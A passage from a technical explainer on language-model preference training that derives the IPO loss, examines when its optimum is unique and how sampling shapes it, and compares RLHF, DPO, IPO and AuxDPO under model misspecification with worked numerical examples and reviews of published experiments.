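$$h_\pi(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}$$

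If we take logarithms of the optimum for two responses and subtract, the normaliser cancels, as it did for DPO:

$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{w(x,y) - w(x,y')}{\beta}$$

We can look for the policy that satisfies this equation by minimising the squared error over pairs drawn from $\mu$:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y') - \frac{w(x,y) - w(x,y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

We don't know the win rates. For each pair we have only a label $I(y,y')$, equal to 1 if the labeller preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing $w(x,y) - w(x,y')$ with this label changes the loss only by a constant. The errors from this replacement cancel only when we average over all pairs. For any particular pair, the label averages to $g(x,y,y')$, which usually differs from the gap between the win rates.

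To see why, fix the prompt and write $f(y)$ for the log-ratio of $y$, so that $h_\pi(y,y') = f(y) - f(y')$. When we expand the square, the only term that involves both the policy and the target is their product. With the label as the target, averaging over opponents turns $I$ into $w(y)$ in the term containing $f(y)$. In the term containing $f(y')$ it turns $I$ into $1 - w(y')$, because a label of 1 means that $y'$ lost. So

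$$\mathbb{E}[h_\pi I] = \mathbb{E}[f(y)\,w(y)] - \mathbb{E}[f(y)\,(1 - w(y))] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\,(2w(y) - 1)\big]$$

With the win rates as the target, the product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(y) - f(y'))(w(y) - w(y'))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(y)\,w(y)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[w(y)]$$

Responses from $\mu$ beat other responses from $\mu$ half the time on average, so $\mathbb{E}[w(y)] = \tfrac12$ and the two expressions are equal. The proof requires $y$ and $y'$ to be independent draws from the same policy, so the guarantee does not cover a dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's.

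Each comparison provides two terms, one with the winner first and a label of 1, and one with the loser first and a label of 0. Writing $h$ for $h_\pi(y_w,y_l)$, their average is

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

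For a single comparison, the loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap is $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ and rises again if the gap grows larger, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling. In the two-response example, where $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ is 0.5, four fifths of the labels pull the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ towards 0.5 and one fifth pull it towards $-0.5$. The average loss is lowest at 0.3, which matches the closed-form solution.

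### When the optimum is unique

Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has exactly one minimum, whether local or global, if $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can produce exactly the same responses and the search covers only policies with that same set of responses. They describe a policy by its logits, one free number $s(y)$ for each response, whose exponentials give the probabilities after normalisation. The loss is quadratic in the logits, and its curvature comes from the sum

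$$\sum_{y,y'} \mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)^2$$

This sum grows in every direction except the one that raises all the logits by the same amount. Moving in that direction leaves the policy unchanged, so only one policy attains the minimum.

They show why the condition matters with an example of three responses in which $\mu$ produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The loss then fixes the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$ but does not constrain $\pi(y_3)$. With our 80% preference, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the ratio must be $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. A policy with probabilities 0.38, 0.28 and 0.33 satisfies this, but so does one with 0.057, 0.043 and 0.9, which nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged.

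When $\mu$ is a language model with the usual output layer, it gives every response some probability, so the condition nominally holds. But a finite dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, which is closer to the counterexample. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the DPO and IPO losses both depend on the policy only through the difference of log-ratios. If training halves the probability of both responses in a pair, neither loss changes, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Even a perfectly fitted IPO loss therefore fixes only the relative probabilities of the compared responses.

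Hu and colleagues draw another criticism from the same fact. Suppose the reference policy is already optimal for some prompts, by whatever standard. They prove, under mild assumptions, that no loss in a broad family including DPO and IPO can improve the policy on other prompts without making it worse on these. In our example, suppose the reference policy already produces $y_1$ 80% of the time, matching the share of the public that prefers it. At $\beta = 1$, IPO raises this to 84% and DPO to 94%. The increase is a defect if the developer wants the policy to reproduce the spread of human preferences. If the developer wants to give people more of what they prefer, the increase is intended, and two-stage RLHF produces it too.

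The uniqueness proof also assumes that every logit can vary freely, which is not true of any real training run. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) added a weight-decay penalty, which favours small parameters, to both RLHF and DPO in a three-response simulation. The two methods' results agreed without the penalty and differed more as it increased. Early stopping also constrains training. Hu, He and Wipf warn that constraints may affect IPO similarly, because its derivation also starts from an unconstrained optimum.

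### The original experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems, with no prompt and three or four possible responses. The policy was a list of logits, which they trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser. They repeated each run with ten random seeds.

In one problem, the data held three comparisons, in which $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $a$ beat $c$. DPO converged to always producing $a$ at every value of $\beta$ tested, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when $\beta$ was large. At $\beta = 1$, IPO's target is for each winner to lead its loser by 0.5 in log-probability, but if $a$ leads $b$ by 0.5 and $b$ leads $c$ by 0.5, then $a$ must lead $c$ by 1. The least-squares compromise has leads of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, which gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

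In another problem, one response, $c$, never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO reduced its probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, whereas IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on $\beta$. They consider this case much more common in real data, where most responses appear once or twice. The dataset they print holds only two comparisons, both between $a$ and $b$, with one win each. Neither method's loss function would then depend on $c$, so the printed list seems to be incomplete. The claim holds if $c$ has lost a comparison. If one loss to $b$ is added, DPO's optimum gives $c$ a probability of zero, and IPO's gives it 0.23 at $\beta = 1$.

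The last problem had four responses, with a preference cycle among the first three. Response $y_1$ beat $y_2$ 99% of the time, and $y_4$ beat each of the others 75% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favoured $y_4$ and DPO favoured $y_1$. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, which the log-odds magnify.

That explanation doesn't work if all pairs of the four responses are compared equally often. The average win rate is then 0.69 for $y_4$ and 0.50 for $y_1$, and a balanced Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, so it ranks $y_4$ above $y_1$. The average log-odds are also higher for $y_4$, at 0.82 against 0.60. DPO's choice of $y_1$ must therefore depend on something else in the experiment, such as unequal sampling of the pairs. This problem doesn't affect the results for unanimous labels, which follow directly from the two losses.

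### Tests on language models

In 2025, Hu and colleagues tested two new losses against DPO and IPO on a language model. One of the new losses measures how far the preference probabilities implied by the policy are from a weighted average of people's preferences and those implied by the reference policy. They trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and on a dataset of film reviews. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's replies with the preferred replies in the test data. Both new losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. These results suggest that both older losses can be improved, but they give little evidence about which of the two is better.

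Hu and colleagues also confirm that, with one label per pair, IPO's exact minimum depends on the reference policy, unlike DPO's. Models trained with DPO nonetheless often stay near the reference policy. The researchers attribute this to implicit constraints such as early stopping. IPO's theoretical advantage may therefore be smaller in practice.

In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarise articles. They used online versions of IPO and DPO, which draw both responses from the current policy. A separate 3-billion-parameter network, trained on 92,820 human comparisons, estimated which response people would prefer. The language model PaLM 2 rated online IPO's summaries above online DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points across pairs of training runs. It rated them above summaries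 from two-stage RLHF 79.1% of the time.

The gap between IPO and RLHF is hard to interpret because the tuning was uneven. Calandriello and colleagues chose the RLHF model by comparing several runs against the starting model after 10,000 steps. They then tuned each of the other methods to beat that RLHF model, over as many as 30,000 steps. They tuned IPO and DPO the same way, so the comparison between those two is fairer.

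Overfitting to unanimous labels probably doesn't explain IPO's lead over DPO, though, because the labels were the network's estimated probabilities, so a pair could count as 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. The experiment also doesn't test training without a second network, since both methods used one. Calandriello and colleagues found that the two methods behaved very similarly at small $\beta$, but IPO's performance fell much faster as $\beta$ increased. The table above shows why one would expect this.

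### The reward that remains

IPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the average win rate $w(x,y)$ as the reward, so it still ranks responses by a single score.

Rearranging the loss makes this clearer. If a share $g$ of labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$, the average loss for the pair equals a constant plus

$$\left(h_\pi(y,y') - \frac{g(x,y,y') - \tfrac12}{\beta}\right)^2$$

This is a least-squares fit of the model $g = \tfrac12 + \beta\,h_\pi$. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it explains each preference by the gap between two scores, but the link is a straight line instead of the logistic curve. Unlike a method that relies on Bradley–Terry, IPO still reaches its stated objective however badly its model fits individual pairs, provided both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, because the fitted scores then still give the exact average win rates.

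The objective itself depends on $\mu$. A response's win rate varies with the responses the developer samples, unlike its Bradley–Terry score, which is fixed up to a constant when that model holds. In the A-B-C cycle, with its 90% majorities, a uniform $\mu$ gives all three responses a win rate of 0.5. If $\mu$ instead produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the win rates become 0.50 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.60 for C, even though nobody's preferences have changed. IPO now favours C, because C beats A and A is the most common opponent. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, it gives C a probability of 0.67.

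Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this dependence in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. Assuming a uniform reference policy, they prove that for any fixed $\mu$, there are preferences under which one response beats every other in a majority vote but IPO does not give it the highest probability. The medical example is such a case when $\mu$ is uniform, because the blunt answer is the majority winner but has a win rate of 0.57, against 0.63 for the cautious answer.

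They also prove that for any set of preferences with such a winner, some choice of $\mu$ puts it first. In the medical example, this happens when refusals make up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. The developer would have to know the preferences to choose $\mu$ this way, and Chen and colleagues leave estimating them to future work. Sampling can also push the best response far down the ranking. For any number of responses above two, they construct preferences without a cycle for which the choice of $\mu$ can put the best response in any position except last.

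Chen and colleagues prove that IPO keeps the right order for every $\mu$ if preferences don't weaken with distance in the ranking. That is, if most people prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as either of the other two. All Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition. The medical example doesn't, because everyone prefers the cautious answer to the refusal but only 60% prefer the blunt answer to the refusal.

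Even then, the distances between responses depend on $\mu$. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true, two good responses have scores of 1 and 0, and a bad one has a score of $-5$. Both good responses beat the bad one more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with it barely separate them. The good responses' win rates differ by only 0.05 if 80% of the responses from $\mu$ are bad, but by 0.21 if 10% are. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favours the better response by 1.6 to 1 in the first case and by 8 to 1 in the second. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when there are a few good responses among many bad ones, shifting $\mu$ towards the better responses makes the trained policy more concentrated. DPO avoids the problem when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

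### Training in rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons from the model they have just trained and then train it again. In IPO, each round's policy becomes the next round's $\mu$, which changes the reward.

In the cycle this can go on forever. Start from the policy above, which gives C a probability of 0.67 at $\beta = 0.1$, and keep the reference policy uniform. B beats C, so the next round favours B, with a probability of 0.73. A beats B, so the round after that favours A, with 0.72. Chen and colleagues give a condition under which such oscillation must occur. Let $\lambda$ be the share of responses that come from the current policy, with the rest sampled uniformly, and let $\alpha$ measure how far the developer moves the reference policy towards the current one, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a complete replacement. If each majority in the cycle is $\tfrac12 + a$, then in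 this report's notation the even mixture is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Here $a = 0.4$. With a fixed reference policy and all responses sampled from the current policy, any $\beta$ below 0.23 causes oscillation. Sampling only a quarter of the responses from the current policy lowers this threshold to 0.06. If the developer replaces the reference policy completely in every round, no value of $\beta$ prevents oscillation.

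Calandriello and colleagues prove that the online IPO loss is stationary exactly at the equilibrium of the regularised game used in Nash learning. For this cycle and a uniform reference policy, that equilibrium is the even mixture. This is consistent with the behaviour of the process above, because training can stop at a stationary point but isn't guaranteed to reach it. Online IPO also changes the policy a little after each batch of samples, whereas the process above solves the whole problem against the old $\mu$ before collecting new data.

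Without a cycle, repeated rounds can instead make the policy's responses less varied. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy eventually puts nearly all its probability on the top response if people's preferences are consistent in the sense above and meet an added strictness condition, and if the reference policy is replaced in every round. Keeping the reference policy partly fixed prevents complete collapse, but the trained policy still becomes more concentrated as $\frac{\lambda}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$ grows.

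They checked these predictions on preferences constructed from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the gap between its scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with consistent ones. They applied the IPO formula for 3,000 rounds without training a language model. Oscillation and concentration both increased with $\alpha$ and with $\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$, as predicted. The cycles came from switching qualities between pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people's overall preferences are cyclic. Chen and colleagues find the same two failures when they iterate DPO, so a developer can't avoid them just by returning to the Bradley–Terry score.

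## When the model cannot express the right answer

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real network can't, because the probabilities of different responses all depend on the same parameters, so changing one may unavoidably change another. Reward models have the same limitation. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true function, and more data doesn't fix this.

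Shi and colleagues isolate the problem by comparing two-stage RLHF and DPO under three assumptions: the developer has unlimited comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and training always finds the minimum of the loss. They judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, which we call its net reward. The outcome depends on whether the reward network can express the true reward and whether the policy network can express the optimal policy.

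| | Reward network adequate | Reward network too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network adequate** | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy network too limited** | RLHF at least as good | No general winner; tie if both have the same limits |

### Why each result holds

The two methods tie when both networks are adequate, which is the equivalence described earlier. A small example, adapted from Shi and colleagues' proofs, illustrates the other cases. A prompt has three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, $\beta = 0.1$, and labellers compare every pair equally often. The ideal policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, for a net reward of 0.96.

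Now suppose that the policy network has a single parameter $\theta$, and that its probabilities for the three responses are

$$\pi_\theta \propto \big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

This network can favour $y_1$ over $y_2$ or the reverse, but the log-probability of $y_3$ always lies midway between theirs. With an adequate reward model, RLHF learns the true rewards and then searches the available policies for the one with the highest net reward. By definition, no other available policy can beat the result. Here RLHF chooses a large $\theta$, so that the policy nearly always produces $y_1$, for a net reward of 0.89. (A large negative $\theta$, which favours $y_2$, does equally well.)

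DPO instead chooses the $\theta$ whose implicit rewards best predict the labels. A positive $\theta$ correctly predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, but wrongly predicts that they prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$. A negative $\theta$ gets the first comparison wrong and the second right. The best fit is $\theta = 0$, so DPO stays at the reference policy, with a net reward of 0.67.

Collecting fresh comparisons doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a version of this example, online DPO also stays at the reference policy. It stays there even with a sampling scheme that other researchers designed to make online DPO follow the RLHF objective more closely.

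The result reverses if we swap the limitations, so that the policy can take any form but the reward network must score $y_3$ midway between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Fitting the reward model is now the same calculation that made DPO fail. It gives all three responses equal scores, so RLHF has no differences in reward to optimise and the policy stays at the reference. DPO can fit the labels exactly and finds the ideal policy.

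When neither the reward network nor the policy network can express the right answer, the comparison between RLHF and DPO depends on how the networks' limits differ. If the reward network can express exactly the same scores as the policy's implicit reward, both methods fit the same scores to the same labels. DPO's policy is already optimal for those scores, so RLHF's second stage produces the same policy.

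Online DPO can then beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF. Shi and colleagues give an example with the one-parameter policy, true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$, and $\theta$ restricted to lie between $-2$ and 2. Ordinary DPO and RLHF both give the best response, $y_1$, a probability of 0.59, whereas online DPO raises it to 0.87. The preference for $y_2$ over $y_3$ pulls $\theta$ down, but online DPO compares those two responses less often as $y_1$ becomes more common.

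If the reward network and the policy network have different limits, either RLHF or DPO can do better, even when one network can express everything the other can and more. In one of their constructions, the true rewards for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are again 1, 1 and 0, and the reward network can express only one reward, which wrongly favours $y_1$ over $y_2$. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because following the wrong reward happens to make $y_3$ less likely.

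### Which network faces the harder task

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A language model writes one token at a time, so the optimal policy must decide how strongly to favour a token before the response is complete. They show that this depends on a value $q$. It equals the reward for a complete response, and for an unfinished response $y_{\le t}$ it is

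$$q(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{\,q(x,\, y_{\le t},\, s)/\beta}\right]$$

where $s$ is the next token.

Suppose a correct solution to a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1, an incorrect one gets 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference policy solves the problem half the time from a given opening, that opening has a $q$ of 0.72. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, $q$ is 0.25. A reward model only needs to recognise a correct solution, but a DPO policy must also encode how likely the reference policy is to reach one from each opening.

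The policy in RLHF may be equally unable to express these values. But RLHF learns the reward separately, so the policy's limits don't distort the reward, and the second stage can then search for the best policy within those limits. However, developers may use a much smaller network for the reward model than for the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, which makes a misspecified reward more likely.

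### A test on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. A second GPT-2 Large, which other researchers had trained to score harmlessness, served as the true reward. Shi and colleagues limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. They limited the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer on the dataset's safety labels. In the conditions with an adequate reward model, RLHF used the true reward itself.

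RLHF did better than DPO when it had the true reward and the policy was limited. DPO did better when the reward model was limited and the policy was fully trainable. DPO also did better when both were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the weak reward model. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

RLHF increasingly outperformed online DPO as the researchers scaled the rewards by factors from 0.4 up to 4, even though both networks were adequate and the two methods should have tied. Their theory predicts this gap because online DPO's gradient closely matches that of the RLHF objective only while the implicit reward is close to the true one. Larger rewards make errors in the implicit reward matter more.

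The design favoured DPO whenever the reward model was limited. DPO trained on exact preference probabilities, calculated from the true reward for each new pair of responses, while RLHF relied on a poor reward model fitted in advance. The experiment shows that a poor reward model harms RLHF, but not that DPO would outperform RLHF if both had to learn from the same fixed dataset. The researchers also replaced PPO with a simpler regression loss for stability.

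### How DPO can lower the reward

In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, DPO merely fails to improve on the reference policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that it can also make the policy worse. They prove that DPO finds the implicit reward that solves

$$\min_{\hat r}\; \sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(g(x,y,y') \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

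where $n(y,y')$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, and $\hat r$ ranges over the implicit rewards that the policy network can express. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto this set. If the true reward belongs to the set, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. If it doesn't, the counts determine where the projection lands.

Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting when no score could fit people's preferences. Here a score fits those preferences perfectly but the network cannot express it, so a large enough network would remove the problem.

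Gopalan and colleagues' example uses the one-parameter policy above, with a uniform reference policy and true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The best response is $y_2$, and the reference policy's mean reward is 2. The table compares the true reward gaps with those the implicit reward can express.

| Pair | True gap | Implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_3$ | 1 | $\beta\theta$ |
| $y_2$ over $y_3$ | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ |
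| $y_1$ over $y_2$ | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ |

Fitting either pair that includes $y_2$ requires a negative $\theta$, which would make $y_2$ more likely, but fitting the remaining pair requires a positive one. If nearly all the comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$, DPO fits that pair and sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ is about 0.1, and the probabilities of the three responses are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. The best response, $y_2$, has become the least likely, and the mean reward has fallen to 1.97.

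Given the true reward, RLHF chooses a $\theta$ of about $-0.05$ from the same set of policies and raises the mean reward to 2.02. RLHF can't lower the mean reward if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so RLHF chooses a different policy only if the increase in mean reward at least offsets that policy's penalty.

These changes are small because a $\beta$ of 10 keeps the policy close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues also report larger changes for the example, and their figures are consistent with $\beta = 1$. DPO lowered the mean reward by 0.105 with 50 comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_3$ and five of each other pair, but raised it by 0.17 with ten comparisons of each pair.

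Poor coverage doesn't explain the failure either. Other researchers had argued that DPO can fail when the reference policy gives some responses very little probability, but here it gives each response a probability of one third. The failure also doesn't depend on scarce data or imperfect training, since DPO reaches the exact minimum of its loss.

### Why IPO doesn't avoid the problem

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, which can't help in this example because the assumption holds. For each pair, IPO's squared loss pulls the difference in log-ratios towards $\frac{g - 1/2}{\beta}$. For $y_1$ and $y_3$, that difference is $\theta$, and 73% of people prefer $y_1$. If nearly all comparisons are between these two responses and $\beta = 10$, IPO sets $\theta$ to about $0.231/10 = 0.023$. This is a smaller change than DPO makes, but in the same wrong direction. In Gopalan and colleagues' simulation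 with the unbalanced data, IPO lowered the mean reward by 0.031.

The failure can also occur when responses are drawn independently from the behaviour policy $\mu$, as IPO's proof requires. Suppose that $\mu$ rarely produces $y_2$ and produces $y_1$ and $y_3$ about half the time each, so that most comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$. The average win rate is then 0.81 for $y_2$ and 0.62 for $y_1$. Maximising IPO's own objective, total preference minus the KL penalty, over the one-parameter policies would give a $\theta$ of about $-0.01$, so the squared loss gets the direction wrong even by IPO's own standard.

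The error comes from deriving the loss from the objective, because the derivations of both IPO and DPO start from the policy that would be optimal if the model could express any policy. When the model can't express that optimum, fitting the conditions it satisfies can produce a different policy from maximising the objective over the policies the model can express.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method, AuxDPO, that aims for RLHF's policy without training a reward model. It relies on the fact that a restricted policy can't respond to every difference between rewards. In the three-response example with a large $\beta$, RLHF sets

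$$\theta \approx \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{2\beta}$$

so adding the same amount to the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, or any amount to that of $y_3$, leaves its choice essentially unchanged.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable correction $\delta(x,y)$ to each response's implicit reward and fits the corrections together with the policy. It allows only corrections that wouldn't change RLHF's solution. To first order, this means that they must satisfy

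$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big] = 0$$

where the gradient is that of the policy's log-probability at the start of training. In the example, the condition forces $y_1$ and $y_2$ to have the same correction. Matching the true rewards of 2 and 3 then requires $\beta\theta + \delta = 2$ and $-\beta\theta + \delta = 3$, which gives $\delta = 2.5$ and $\beta\theta = -0.5$. A correction of 1 for $y_3$ completes the fit. Since the corrected rewards now match every pair exactly, the counts no longer matter, provided that each pair appears at all. After training, the developer discards the corrections and keeps the policy.

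With $\beta = 10$, the solutions compare as follows.

| Method | $\theta$, nearly all comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ | Mean reward | $\theta$, pairs compared equally often | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.100 | 1.968 | −0.043 | 2.015 |
| IPO | 0.023 | 1.992 | −0.010 | 2.003 |
| AuxDPO | −0.050 | 2.017 | −0.050 | 2.017 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 2.018 | −0.053 | 2.018 |

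AuxDPO is guaranteed to agree with RLHF only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.5$ and a mean reward of 2.20, but the best $\theta$ for RLHF is about $-1$, with a mean reward of 2.42.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, a collection of chosen and rejected responses. In some runs they trained and tested on parts of the same benchmark. In others they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmarks.

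Models trained with AuxDPO gave the chosen response the higher score more often than those trained with DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 46.6%, 47.2% and 52.0%, respectively.

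In further tests, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was significant when only the last block of layers in each network, or a small adapter within that block, was trained, as one would expect if misspecification were the cause. But none of the experiments included two-stage RLHF, so they don't test whether AuxDPO approaches RLHF's policy.

It is also unclear how far the theory explains the results for fully trained models. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than a training batch has responses, so the gradients for different responses are very likely to be linearly independent. If they are, only zero corrections satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty and add a term that keeps the corrections away from zero. The improvement may therefore come partly from some other effect of the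 corrections. AuxDPO also uses more memory than DPO, about 82 GiB compared with 29 GiB on most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### When the reference policy favours the worse response

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF can differ even without a limited network. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if RLHF's optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

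$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The condition fails in the earlier two-response example when the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, the left-hand side is $-2.20$ and the right-hand side is $-1.39$.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO then increases the preferred response's advantage relative to the reference policy without making it more likely than the other response, and that DPO's gradient weakens as this advantage grows. In the example, the weight on a label favouring $y_1$ is 0.5 at the start of training and would fall to 0.1 by the time the two responses became equally likely.

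But the derivation of DPO doesn't need this condition, so both methods still have the same optimum. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF also favours the worse response in such cases, and call this the optimal trade-off between the reward and the penalty.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds to the RLHF objective a constraint that favours the preferred response, and one version needs no reward model. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. In the example, a strict constraint raises the probability of $y_1$ to at least 0.5 but lowers the net reward from 0.26 to 0.18. The method therefore changes the developer's objective as well as bringing DPO closer to RLHF. Setting $\beta$ below 0.63 would also make $y_1$ the more likely response, in both RLHF and DPO.

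### How good the reward model has to be

RLHF's advantage with a limited policy depends on an adequate reward model, and that assumption is open to objection. A reward model is also a finite network, often built from the same language model as the policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a reward network with the same limits as the policy would score $y_1$ two points above $y_2$, so RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO.

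The objection is right that the proof gives RLHF the exact reward, but RLHF can keep its advantage with a much less accurate one. In the same example, its choice depends almost entirely on the gap between the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$. RLHF improves on the reference policy whenever the reward model scores $y_2$ above $y_1$. It does worse than DPO only if the reward model scores $y_1$ more than 2 points above $y_2$, when the true reward of $y_1$ is 1 point lower. Other problems may require a more accurate reward model, and with a finite dataset the model would have to learn the score of $y_2$ from the few comparisons that include it.

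Larger experiments give some support to both methods. Shi and colleagues cite findings that RLHF could beat DPO on Tülu 2 models when it had a good reward model (Ivison et al., 2024) and that it was stronger when the reward signal was perfect (Xu et al., 2024). They also cite the original DPO paper from 2023, in which DPO beat PPO, and note that the paper's reward model, built on GPT-2 Large, was relatively weak. This pattern fits the theory, but the experiments also differed in their models, data and tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of reward model quality.

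Shi and colleagues offer a more general way to compare the methods. RLHF finds the best available policy for its learned reward, and DPO's policy is optimal for its implicit reward, so the methods can be compared by comparing their rewards. A developer could test both rewards on held-out comparisons, but the result would depend on which pairs were in the test set. If the test set were as unbalanced as the training set in Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO's implicit reward would look almost perfect, because it predicts the preference between $y_1$ and $y_3$ correctly. Only comparisons that include $y_2$ would show that it ranks the best response last.

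## How much data each method needs and how it generalises

The misspecification results above assumed unlimited comparisons. With only a few thousand, training may fail to find the right answer even if the network can express it. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO then has the harder learning problem, because a reward is usually easier to learn than a policy.

### What DPO has to learn besides the reward

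As the previous section explained, the optimal policy must allow for how an unfinished response is likely to continue. To separate this from the reward itself, suppose the reward for a response is the sum of rewards for its tokens, and write $r(x, y_{\le t})$ for the reward of the latest token. The value function $v$ measures what the rest of the response is worth. It is zero for a complete response, and otherwise

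$$v(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_{\le t}, s) + v(x, y_{\le t}, s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

We calculate the value backwards from the end of the response. For each unfinished response, we take each possible next token $s$ and add its reward to its value, then average the exponentials of these sums, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. The quantity $q$ in the previous section is the reward earned so far plus this value.

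The optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{(r+v)/\beta}$ and normalises, where $r$ is the token's reward and $v$ is the expected value of what follows it. A reward model needs to learn only $r$, but DPO has to fit $r + v$, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

### A task where the reward needs less data

Shi and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about responses of just two tokens, $a$ and $b$. A list of $d$ numerical features, $\psi(a)$, describes the first token, and a similar list, $\psi(a,b)$, describes the pair. The reward is

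$$r(a,b) = \beta\, w_s \cdot \psi(a) + \beta\, \psi_1(a,b), \qquad \psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + w_d \cdot \psi(a)$$

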